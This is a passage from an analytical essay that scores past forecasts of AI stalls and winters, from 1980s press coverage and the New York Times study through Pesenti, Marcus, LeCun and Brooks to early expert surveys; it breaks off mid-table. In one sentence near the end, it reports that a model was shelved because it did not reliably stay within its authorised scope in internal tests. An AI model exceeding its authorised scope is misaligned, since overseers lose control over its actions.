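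The warnings of early 1985 came about two years before LMI's bankruptcy, but it's hard to give them much credit, because articles pointed both ways every year and someone looking back can always find one that was right. Venture capitalists put more money into LMI in 1985, and within seven months of the warnings, the *Chronicle* was predicting growth.

The best of these warnings was William Bulkeley's in the *Journal* on 31 March 1986, a year and a day before LMI filed for bankruptcy. It was also the most independent, because it came from stock analysts rather than AI researchers or companies. An analyst could worry about IntelliCorp without knowing anything about expert systems, because its shares were trading at about 50 times projected earnings. But the analysts advised only wariness, and their advice was about share prices. Bulkeley reported the cutbacks in 1990, when they were already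 happening.

Published market projections were much worse. Forecasts made in 1986 for AI sales in 1990 ranged from $2 billion, in *Financial World*, to $12 billion, from the consultants Arthur D. Little. Phillips puts actual revenues at around $400 million, so the lowest forecast was about five times the actual figure and the highest about thirty times.

Reporters had trouble seeing inside the firms. In November 1985 *Business Week* profiled Stephen Wyle, a founder of LMI, as a businessman "making it on his own", less than 17 months before the company went bankrupt. LMI was private, so it didn't have to publish its accounts. Even published figures could mislead. Symbolics went public in November 1984. According to Phillips, it shipped machines that year before they worked, to get the sales on its books, and fixed them later.

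Sometimes the companies announced the bad news themselves. An undated Tech Monitor report, seemingly from 1988, covered a quarter in which Teknowledge lost $6.7 million on sales of $3.8 million and decided to cut 60 of its 200 employees. The report called the AI community's slow progress the biggest disappointment of the mid-1980s. Teknowledge itself blamed high costs, falling revenue from its software tools and pressure on prices. One competitor was selling an expert-system shell for $99, while Teknowledge had launched its cheaper product at $12,000. Its troubles were therefore partly a sign that the technology had become cheaper, which doesn't mean that AI had stagnated. Tech Monitor also repeated Teknowledge's assurance that it was financially healthy. Around the end of 1988, Teknowledge merged with another company that was also in financial trouble.

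Phillips argues that in some respects the press created the AI industry and then destroyed it. It is plausible that the press helped create the industry, since publicity brought the companies customers and investors, and Symbolics sold many machines to people who didn't know what to do with them. But the claim that the press destroyed it doesn't fit the dates, because LMI had failed and government interest had waned before the worst coverage appeared. Phillips's thesis also gives enough other causes to explain the collapse, including inexperienced managers, products that would not connect to customers' databases, and cheaper general-purpose computers.

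### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

A few memorable articles can't show whether the press as a whole foresaw the busts or reacted to them. Fast and Horvitz tried to measure coverage systematically, using more than three million articles that the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016. They extracted every paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", over 8,000 of them, and paid three online workers to read each paragraph.

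The workers rated each paragraph on five-point scales for how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future. They also marked any specific hopes or concerns they found. Fast and Horvitz averaged the ratings, counted an article as optimistic if it scored above the midpoint and pessimistic if below, and grouped the articles by year. Workers agreed 97% of the time on whether a paragraph was about AI, but only 70% of the time on whether it was optimistic.

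An article could count as pessimistic without forecasting a stall, for example if it warned that robots would take people's jobs but its author expected AI to advance quickly. The closest measure of stall forecasts is a concern called "lack of progress", meaning that AI was advancing more slowly than expected.

The share of the newspaper's AI articles that raised this concern peaked in 1988, after the market for Lisp machines had collapsed. DARPA's cuts also came in 1988, and yearly figures can't show whether the cuts or the peak came first. These data therefore don't support the chain reaction described in *AI winter*, in which the press becomes pessimistic before funders do.

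*Times* coverage of AI fell from about 1987 and reached its lowest point in 1995. Its tone changed much less, and optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the 30 years. The *Times* seems to have responded to the bust mainly by writing less about AI.

The study has two weaknesses as a test of foresight. Its coverage begins in 1986, about a year before the bust, so it can't show whether doubts were already rising when the AAAI panel met. It also labeled a paragraph with a concern if a single worker voted for it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

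Coverage preceded one turn, but it was an upturn. Coverage began to rise sharply in late 2009, more than two years before the usual starting date of the neural-network boom. Fast and Horvitz call the cause unclear, but point to the revival of neural networks and to a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar, California. Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, had co-chaired the group that met there. If that story helped start the rise, reporters were again following insiders.

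### Whose doubts were they?

*Fortune* printed warnings before any of the articles in the table appeared, but they came from insiders: Winston in 1982, then Minsky and Schank in 1984. In March 1988 the trade magazine *Manufacturing Engineering* gave its last page to the MIT researcher Rodney Brooks, who wrote in *AI: great expectations* that AI had repeatedly raised high hopes and that "sometimes expectations are dashed" (Brooks, 1988). A month earlier, the general magazine *Insight* (1988) had described a history of "fits and starts" in a feature on Simon and Newell's early programs.

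The best count of journalists' sources comes from a later period. Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018) analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six British news outlets. Industry supplied more of the sources than any other group, and the coverage often repeated companies' self-interested claims. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and other initiatives.

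The study covered one country during a boom, and nobody seems to have made a similar count for the 1980s. It also found that editors made some choices of their own, with right-leaning outlets emphasising economics and geopolitics and left-leaning ones emphasising ethics and discrimination. But those choices concerned AI's effects on society, and the outlets often assumed that AI would be influential.

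Shared sources matter because they make a warning look better supported than it is. Suppose there is an 18% chance of a bust in the next five years, roughly the rate that AI's history suggested in 1984. Suppose also that an expert is twice as likely to sound worried before a bust as at other times. Each independent warning then doubles the odds:

new odds = old odds × 2

Three experts who reached their doubts separately would raise the estimated chance of a bust from 18% to about 64%. Three articles quoting the same expert would raise it only to about 31%, as much as one article would. One article is still useful to someone who doesn't know the expert.

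### Reporters who knew the field

Specialist science reporters are the best candidates for an independent press forecast, since they could compare salesmen's claims with researchers' views. George Johnson did this at the 1984 AAAI meeting. One exhibitor's brochure claimed "We've built a better brain" and noted that expert systems don't get sick, resign or retire early. Johnson compared some of the amplified sales pitches to those of carnival barkers, though he found IBM, Xerox and Digital more restrained. He also described John McCarthy amid the noise with his eyes closed and his head in his hands.

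Johnson noticed the gap between the claims and the science about three years before the bust. He made the point partly through McCarthy, an insider, so his scepticism wasn't wholly independent, but it took judgement to watch McCarthy instead of the salesmen. However, he was describing a mood and did not forecast what would happen to the companies. Waldrop of *Science*, the journalist on that year's panel, did not forecast a bust either.

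The trade press knew the AI companies well. Harvey Newquist wrote a detailed history of the AI business and the people who ran it, published in 1994, seven years after LMI's bankruptcy. Phillips relied on it heavily, including for the story of the Symbolics machines that did not work, and thanks Newquist for the industry press's view of events.

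## Who has forecast a stall since 2011, and how have those forecasts fared?

By the spring of 2011 newspapers were writing about AI more often, but some of the people who had built the field thought it had lost its way. That May, MIT marked its 150th anniversary with a symposium on brains, minds and machines. According to MIT News' *Of minds and machines*, its theme was that AI, cognitive science and neuroscience should become ambitious again. The event helped to launch a new MIT research programme on intelligence, so the organisers had an incentive to say that the field needed a fresh start.

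Marvin Minsky spoke on the first evening and spent most of his ten minutes reminiscing. According to the transcript, InfiniteMIT's *Brains, Minds and Machines*, he also asked why nobody could send robots to repair the Japanese nuclear reactors that had failed that March. He answered that robotics had made a lot of progress in the 1960s and 1970s and "then something went wrong". He said students now built robots that danced or played soccer, and did not try to make them smarter.

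Patrick Winston was blunter. He offered a "simulation" of Minsky's account of the previous 20 years of progress in AI, apparently stood in silence, and then announced that the simulation was over. He blamed the 1980s, when researchers found that AI was useful and were drawn into business. The Cold War had ended, and sponsors wanted quick demonstrations. The field had also split into communities around mechanisms, such as neural networks or genetic algorithms, and each worked on whatever problems its mechanism could handle.

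These complaints were about a stall that had already happened. Nobody on the panel forecast another, and Winston said he was romantic about the future as well as the past. Tomaso Poggio, one of the organisers, forecast an upturn. He said enthusiasm for AI swept through science about every 25 years, as it had in the 1960s and around 1985, and that another wave was due, partly because computers had become so powerful.

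Poggio was right within a year and a half. In the autumn of 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in ImageNet, an annual contest in recognising objects in photographs. The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. That result began the deep learning boom. (Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers.)

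The breakthrough came from one of the communities that Winston had blamed, and it owed more to large datasets and fast chips than to the brain science that Poggio wanted to bring in. The approach was already known in 2011. Language Log's *Keynote Panel* transcribes a question in which the moderator, Steven Pinker, asked Noam Chomsky and Minsky about AI's new direction of learning from enormous amounts of experience.

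### Measured progress since the boom began

No AI winter has followed the 2012 result. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*, put the four companies' planned investment for the year at about $725 billion, up from $410 billion in 2025. This limits what we can learn from the period, because no forecast of a winter could have come true, and anyone who always predicted that there would be none has a perfect record. Among forecasts of a stall, only narrower ones could have come true, such as a forecast that one method of improving AI would run out.

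Capabilities have also kept growing. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests in its Capabilities Index. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives OpenAI's GPT-4 a score of 125.8 in March 2023 and its o1 model 142.3 in December 2024. Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives 167 to the OpenAI model of that name, released in September 2026. The best score rose by about 16.5 points in the first 21 months and 24.7 in the next 21. Most of the speedup came in 2024, and since then the index has climbed at a fast but steady rate of roughly 15 points a year.

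Epoch also runs FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems whose hardest level is Tier 4. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and corrected the set in between. OpenAI had also paid for much of the original problem set and had access to it. Neither the corrections nor OpenAI's involvement could account for a rise from 5% to 97.6%.

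METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time skilled people take, and most of the tasks are in software. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable because the test has too few long tasks. METR had revised its method in March 2026, which lowered recent values by up to 20%.

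A stall that began in the summer of 2026 would therefore not yet show up on METR's chart, and Tier 4 has no problems left that could reveal one. All three measures favour tasks with checkable answers, and companies know which tests outsiders will quote. The measures are good evidence against the claim that AI stopped improving, but much weaker evidence about how useful it has become.

### Running out of money and data

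In July 2019 Jerome Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, told a conference that researchers could not keep increasing their computing tenfold every year, as an OpenAI analysis found they had since 2012. He expected them to keep using more and to keep gaining from it, but more slowly, VentureBeat (2019) reported. VentureBeat also mentioned a cheaper approach, citing Pluribus, a poker program trained with only $150 of cloud computing.

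In December Pesenti went further, telling *Wired* that an experiment might now cost seven figures but would never cost nine or ten, because "nobody can afford that". He said that "we're going to hit the wall" and that in many ways the field already had. JL (2019) excerpted the interview on a blog, including Pesenti's qualification that not every area had reached the limit.

Pesenti's two forecasts can be checked against the cost of GPT-4. At ten times a year, an experiment that cost a few million dollars in 2019 would have cost a few hundred million in 2021 and a few billion in 2022. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that it had cost more than $100 million. If the cost was in the hundreds of millions, spending grew more slowly than tenfold a year, as Pesenti forecast in July. But within about three years it also passed the limit he set in December.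 He underestimated what companies would pay once the results looked valuable.

He later changed his tone. In December 2022, after leaving the company, he appeared on the Weights & Biases podcast, in an episode titled *Jerome Pesenti*. He was excited about progress in language models but still sceptical of the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most mental tasks).

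Ilya Sutskever, one of the three researchers behind the 2012 network, co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024 to start another company. At the NeurIPS conference that December, he said that pre-training "as we know it" would end. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict text from a large part of the internet. Developers had improved models by adding both computing power and text, and Sutskever argued that computing power would keep growing but that there was only one internet. He suggested that systems that act on their own, artificially generated data and more computing when a model answers might take its place.

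Sutskever forecast the end of pre-training, not of progress, and gave no date. The early evidence is mixed. The companies got large gains from newer methods, including the extra computing he mentioned. But in November 2025 Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini project, said that better pre-training had helped give Gemini 3 as large a jump as he had seen, with no walls in sight. Vinyals was praising his employer's new product, but he was also well placed to judge, having written with Sutskever the 2014 paper that NeurIPS was honouring when Sutskever gave his talk.

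Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, forecast slow progress in an October 2025 interview that Dwarkesh Patel titled *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. People sometimes count him as a sceptic because of it. Karpathy thought that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, lacked basic abilities such as learning continuously from experience, but that researchers could solve these problems in about ten years. He was therefore forecasting steady progress until around 2035, and a stall before then would make his forecast wrong.

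### Critics who preferred other approaches

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University who founded a machine-learning company, is the most persistent forecaster of a stall. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he wrote that deep learning might well be approaching a wall. He listed ten weaknesses, such as its need for huge amounts of data and its difficulty with reasoning, and warned that hype could bring on another AI winter. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022, he argued that the "scaling laws", which relate a model's size to its performance, are observed patterns that may not hold forever. He also argued that systems should combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

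Marcus was right that the scaling laws are not laws of nature, but that is a reason for uncertainty and doesn't imply that a wall is close. GPT-4 appeared about a year after his second article, and the time horizons METR measures have since grown more than 250-fold. His criticisms of the models' weaknesses have held up better. Language models still make up facts, and AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research, has a chapter on factuality and trustworthiness. Developers have also connected models to calculators, search engines and programs that check proofs, which is a limited version of the combination he recommended.

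According to *AGI has arrived* (Expansión, 2026), Marcus disputed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra amounted to AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test on which Astra did very well, did not claim that it was AGI either. Marcus's latest objection doesn't repeat his earlier forecasts, because a model can fall short of AGI without AI having stalled.

Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He is an insider in deep learning, but he works on a rival approach to language models, systems that learn from video and other sensory data. In January 2022 he offered an unusually clear test. He said everyone knows that pushing a table also moves an object on it, but nobody writes this down, so not even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would learn it. Within a year, ChatGPT could usually say what would happen to the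 object, having learned this from text that never stated it directly.

In 2023 he gave a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, then the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is:

P = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of one in a thousand per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right about 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that such models could not be fixed.

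The formula is correct if no mistake can be undone and *e* stays the same, but neither condition has held. Models now reread their work, run the code they have written and go back when it fails. METR's figures show how far the effective error rate has fallen. If a model has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need, that chance must have fallen by a factor of about 270 for the model to succeed half the time at 16 hours instead of at 3.5 minutes. LeCun was right that the error rate had to fall for models to handle longer tasks.

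Yann LeCun's wider claim is still open. In September 2026, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, he called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He gave no deadline, and if a developer reached that level by adding enough other components to a language model, both sides could claim to have been right.

### Rodney Brooks keeps score

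Rodney Brooks, who warned of dashed expectations in 1988, has done more than any other sceptic to make his forecasts checkable. At the 2011 symposium he took a set of keys out of his pocket and said he wasn't at all confident he could design a robot to do the same. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every January until 2050. He labelled each one NET ("no earlier than" a given year), BY (by a given year) or NIML ("not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050).

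Brooks has been right about robots so far. He had predicted that no laboratory would, before 2026, demonstrate a robot that could cope with a cluttered home and even a single step, and in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) he found no such demonstration. He had also predicted that robots able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, or to carry a parcel from a van into a house, would not be in use before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he saw no real progress towards either and gave himself both points 18 months early. He still expects dexterous robot hands between 2030 and 2040.

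A "no earlier than" forecast is easy to get right, though, because it fails only if the event comes early and succeeds if the event never comes. A "by" forecast fails if the event comes late or never, and Brooks says his have mostly been too optimistic. He also has some freedom in deciding what counts. For driverless taxis, he relaxed his definition to include Waymo's cars, which ask remote staff for help, and he still expects that they won't reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and planned to be in ten by the end of 2026.

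Brooks's forecasts about language models have fared worse. In his January 2021 scorecard, Brooks (2021) likened GPT-3 to a ouija board and wrote that its rants would not let it be "part of any serious product". Eighteen months later GitHub was selling Copilot, a programming assistant that ran on a descendant of GPT-3. In January 2023 he wrote that language models "may find a niche" and that their novelty would wear off when people tried to build real systems with them (Slashdot, *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions*). Several of the world's most valuable companies now sell products built on language models.

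In 2018, Brooks predicted that the popular press would report by 2020 that the era of deep learning was over. In 2021 he scored this as having happened, citing *The Economist*. Such stories did appear, but they were wrong. He also predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that its key paper already existed. He counts language models as fulfilling this, since they became famous in 2023 and the design they use dates from 2017. But language models are deep learning, so they can hardly be what came after it. On whether he saw them coming, Brooks says "No and yes", which is about right.

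His forecasts have been accurate about building robots and wrong about the rival technology. He has built robots for decades, and one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. For the decade to 2036, he predicts that the hands of humanoid robots will remain "pathetic" next to human ones. He also doubts that the results of the next ten years will repay the money going into AI and robotics, which is the closest he comes to forecasting a commercial bust.

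### What researchers told AAAI about scaling

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whose 1984 meeting made the phrase "AI winter" famous, asked researchers about the future of the field. The Decoder reported that 24 experienced researchers had studied 17 topics for AAAI between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025, and that 475 people had answered an accompanying survey. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 19% worked for companies and 53% were in North America. According to figures that Teun van der Weij posted on the forum LessWrong, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

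A respondent could doubt that scaling alone would produce AGI and still expect AI to improve quickly for another decade, but people have read the answers as a forecast that AI is about to stall. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reported that hundreds of researchers thought the field was pursuing AGI in the wrong way. The question had no date and covered current AI approaches in general, while The Decoder's headline was about language models.

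The term "current approaches" has become harder to interpret since 2025. Developers have made much of their recent progress by training models on problems with checkable answers and letting them reason for longer. Some respondents may have seen this as a current approach, and others as the new idea they thought was missing. No result could show that the 76% were wrong, so the survey gets no score as a stall forecast.

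It doesn't add much independent weight to the sceptics above either. Brooks chaired the report's chapter on how perceptions of AI compare with reality, and Smith (2026), in *AAAI presidential panel*, lists him and Marcus among the four speakers in AAAI's later video discussion of it. The 475 respondents gave their own views, but the chapter and Brooks's scorecards are not independent of each other.

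### Philosophers

In the February 2020 editorial *AI and Its New Winter*, Luciano Floridi, then a philosopher at Oxford, argued that anyone who speaks of one AI winter must expect another and had "better be ready" (Floridi, 2020). He defined a winter mildly, as a time when technology, business and the media give up their wilder speculations, investors become choosier and journalists move on to another fashionable topic.

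Floridi took the outside view, and his reasoning was sensible. But he gave no date, and a forecast that an AI winter will return some day can't be proved wrong. OpenAI described GPT-3 three months after his warning, and in the six and a half years since then investors have spent more on AI, and journalists have written more about it, than ever before. Anyone who left the field in 2020 because of his warning would have missed most of the boom.

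Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, has made a more useful forecast. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and computing power, he said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Slowing is less than a stall, and he didn't say how much slowing would count as appreciable. But his forecast has a starting date and is based on how much computing power developers can still add, which outsiders can check.

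### The reports of November 2024 and the reaction to GPT-5

In November 2024 three news organisations reported within a week that progress was slowing. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 (*OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows*). Bloomberg reported disappointments at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (*OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*). Reuters quoted Sutskever saying that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off (*OpenAI and others seek new path to smarter AI as current methods hit limitations*).

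Most of the other sources were unnamed employees and people close to the companies. Reporters learned of the slowdown from insiders, not by testing models. The three reports may have shared some of those sources.

The reports were right about Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was large, expensive and only modestly better, and OpenAI withdrew it from its developer API that summer. Readers who concluded that AI had stopped improving were wrong, because OpenAI had already found another way to improve its models. Two months before the reports, it had previewed o1, which works through a problem at length before answering. Epoch's index has risen faster since the reports than it did before them.

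The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 set off another round of stall forecasts. Many users found the model underwhelming after OpenAI had built up expectations for more than two years. Within a week Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes for *The New Yorker*, published *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* He quoted Marcus, who had been forecasting a wall since 2018, in support. Newport put the forecast as a question, which makes it hard to mark wrong, but AI soon did get much better. Six months later Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon more than three times as long as GPT-5's, and within thirteen months AI had gone from solving about 5% of FrontierMath's hardest problems to solving all of them.

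Journalists who covered the slowdown were more accurate when they reported what employees had seen than when they drew conclusions about the whole field. The reaction to GPT-5 was largely disappointment with one product. GPT-5 followed several smaller releases, including o1 and its successor, so users compared it with the model they had used the month before rather than with GPT-4.

### The leaders who said there was no wall

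Sam Altman replied to the November reports by posting "there is no wall". Measured by what models could do over the next two years, he was right. But his company was raising money at the time, and he would probably have said the same if there had been a wall, so the public could learn very little from his denial.

Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, was more informative because he conceded in December 2024 that the easy gains were gone and further progress was getting harder. He said the next stage would need deeper breakthroughs, though he still expected progress. Progress did continue, as he expected, but the measures show little sign that 2025 was a harder year.

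Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, not only denied that AI was hitting a wall but forecast in March 2025 that it would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. The most favourable place to test this is his own company. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. So fourteen months after the forecast, even Anthropic may not have reached the 90% that he had expected everywhere within six. He was right about the direction but much too early, and few people would call a sceptic's forecast good if it had missed by as much in the other direction.

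### The best current evidence for a stall

The sceptics' strongest evidence in the autumn of 2026 concerns the gap between test scores and useful work. Ramez Naam, a writer and technology investor, argues in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that OpenAI's models have stayed flat on real research tasks from inside the company while improving on public benchmarks. The internal tasks are a good place to look because anyone who expects AI to speed up its own development should expect gains there first, and because it is easier to improve on a public test that many companies have prepared for than on a researcher's actual work.

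Naam's evidence comes from one company's tasks, and the flat scores could mean that those tasks are unusually hard rather than that the models have stopped improving. OpenAI, by contrast, says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has built an "automated research intern" that can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

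*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test in which agents worked on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't support a general rule, but they fit Naam's pattern, since the agents could do the specified part of the job but failed at the part that took judgement.

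Business data support the same conclusion. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (described in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

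The expert-system boom ended when investors left, even though customers kept using the programs, and that could happen again. Capabilities could then keep rising through a bust in funding, as they did in the 1990s. But none of the recent forecasters has put a date on such a bust, and a technology's supporters would also expect flat profits two or three years after companies began to adopt it.

A different kind of slowdown, in which developers withhold models over safety concerns, may already have begun. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. If companies hold back models for long enough, publicly visible progress will level off. That would resemble the wall that some people forecast,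 but they expected it to come from limits of data, money or method, and none of them said that developers would stop because the systems had become too capable to control.

### The record by distance

The table lists the forecasts above that can be scored or will fall due. They were chosen because they were prominent, their wording is on record, and together they cover the range from laboratory to newsroom. They are not a random sample, so the share of false alarms is not the error rate of any group. Sceptics who repeat themselves attract attention, while researchers who quietly expected no stall left little to quote. Altman's denial is included for comparison.

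| Distance | Forecaster | Claim | Deadline | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioner | Pesenti, July 2019 | Computing can't keep growing tenfold a year | None | Hit |
| Practitioner | Pesenti, December 2019 | Nobody can afford a nine-figure experiment | None | False alarm |
| Practitioner | Sutskever, 2024 | Pre-training as we know it will end | None | Open |
| Practitioner | Altman, 2024 | There is no wall | None | Right call so far |
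| Rival practitioner | Marcus, 2018 and 2022 | Deep learning is near, then at, a wall | Implied: soon | Two false alarms |
| Rival practitioner | LeCun, 2022 | Text alone can't teach that objects move with a table | Never | False alarm |
| Rival practitioner | LeCun, 2026 | Language models won't lead to human-level intelligence | None | Open |
| Rival practitioner | Brooks, 2021 | GPT-3 will be in no serious product | None | False alarm |
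| Rival practitioner | Brooks, 2018 | No widely available dexterous robot hands before 2030 | 2030 | Open, on course |
| Philosopher | Floridi, 2020 | An AI winter will return | None | Open; no winter in six years |
| Philosopher | Ord, 2026 | Progress will slow appreciably | From 2027 | Open |
| Journalists | The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters, 2024 | Larger models are bringing smaller gains | Already happening | Hit on pre-training; false alarm as a general stall |
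| Journalist | Newport, 2025 | AI may not get much better | None | False alarm, put as a question |

Both correct forecasts concerned a particular input to AI, and both came from people who had access to the costs or the test results, whether they spoke publicly or to a reporter. Pesenti knew what experiments cost in 2019, but his warning proved wrong because, like the panelists of 1984, he had to guess how other people would spend their money.

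The rivals account for most of the false alarms, partly because their claims were the most specific and so the easiest to prove wrong. LeCun's forecast about the table was better than Floridi's forecast of an AI winter in one respect, because everyone could see within a year that it had failed. Of the forecasts still unresolved, Ord's will be the first that can be checked, in 2027, provided that someone is still running a test hard enough to show a slowdown.

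## Do people closer to AI research expect faster progress, and are they more accurate?

Famous forecasts are a poor guide to what a profession expects, because people remember the bold ones. Surveys and forecasting tournaments ask many people the same question, including some who would never make a public forecast. Their results can show whether people close to AI expect faster progress than others do and, separately, whether their forecasts are more accurate. It is easy to confuse expecting faster progress with being more accurate while a field is advancing quickly, because anyone who always expects rapid progress will then look well informed.

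### The famous forecasts and the 1972 poll

Early AI researchers owe their reputation for optimism to a handful of statements. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years, and in 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky predicted that most of the problem of artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation. Simon's chess forecast came true thirty years late, and in 1980 machines still could not do most people's jobs. In the 1990s, a generation after Minsky's prediction, AI was in a slump.

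Simon and Minsky led two of the most prominent AI groups in the world, so it is tempting to assume that other researchers agreed with them. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published evidence that many did not. It came from the 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists in or near the field, held in the year Lighthill wrote his report. Besides the 27% who expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years and the 42% who expected it to take more than fifty, 32% chose 20 to 50 years. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

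By 1992 the most optimistic 27% were clearly wrong. The 42% who expected such a machine to take more than fifty years were right, since nobody had built one by 2022, whether or not the systems of 2026 qualify. The median answer, fifty years, was also too early, but much better than Simon's twenty.

*Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) compares the 1972 poll with later surveys. In almost all of those surveys, the median respondent expected human-level AI in thirty to forty years, so the practitioners of 1972 were more cautious than most of their successors. Grace counts 63 respondents in the poll, but the collection of published forecasts that Muehlhauser later examined has only eleven others from before 1980. She adds that public statements tend to be more optimistic.

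The poll's respondents seem to have had only five answers to choose from, so some who would have said 35 years may have picked 50. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a page from a research project on the future of AI, notes that Michie's article gives little detail about the method and leaves it unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Nobody asked outsiders the same question, so the answers can't show whether closeness to the work made people more or less optimistic, but they do show that the most quoted insiders were not typical.

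Michie himself sounded more hopeful about the near future. He listed seven abilities that a complete thinking system would need, such as making plans and recovering from mistakes, and found each in at least one experimental program. He concluded that primitive systems with all seven seemed "not very far off". But he admitted that generalising from examples was the least understood of the seven, and that he knew of no objective basis for forecasting the field's progress.

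### The misread spreadsheet

For several years, *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) could be cited as evidence that experts and non-experts forecast AI similarly. Of the 257 predictions in its database, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, 62 of them by experts and 33 by non-experts. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. Among the experts, 21 (34%) expected human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 of the non-experts (39%). Fifteen older predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala saw no sign that expertise improved the predictions.

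In 2016 a researcher at AI Impacts noticed that the published spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that a column labelled "expert authority" seems to have been mistaken for that record. It was one of eight columns showing how each forecaster had arrived at a date, and it marked predictions that rested on an expert's unexplained judgement, whether the forecaster's own or somebody else's. Exactly 62 predictions had that mark and 33 did not. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding rested on an error.

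Some of the column's classifications were odd. Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist who wrote about Shakey, counted as an expert, presumably because he had relied on what researchers told him. Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of AI, counted as a non-expert. Rodney Brooks, Hans Moravec and three others appeared in both groups because they had explained their reasoning only some of the time. Only about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group, so the column was of some use as a sign of expertise, but it was too unreliable to support the conclusion.

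AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* instead sorts the forecasters by occupation into people who work specifically on AGI, other AI researchers, futurists, and everyone else. Its medians cover predictions made since 2000. The last two columns of the table come from Armstrong's recount, which AI Impacts published with the correction.

| Group | Median date for human-level AI | Predictions 10–25 years ahead | Predictions over 75 years ahead |
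|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
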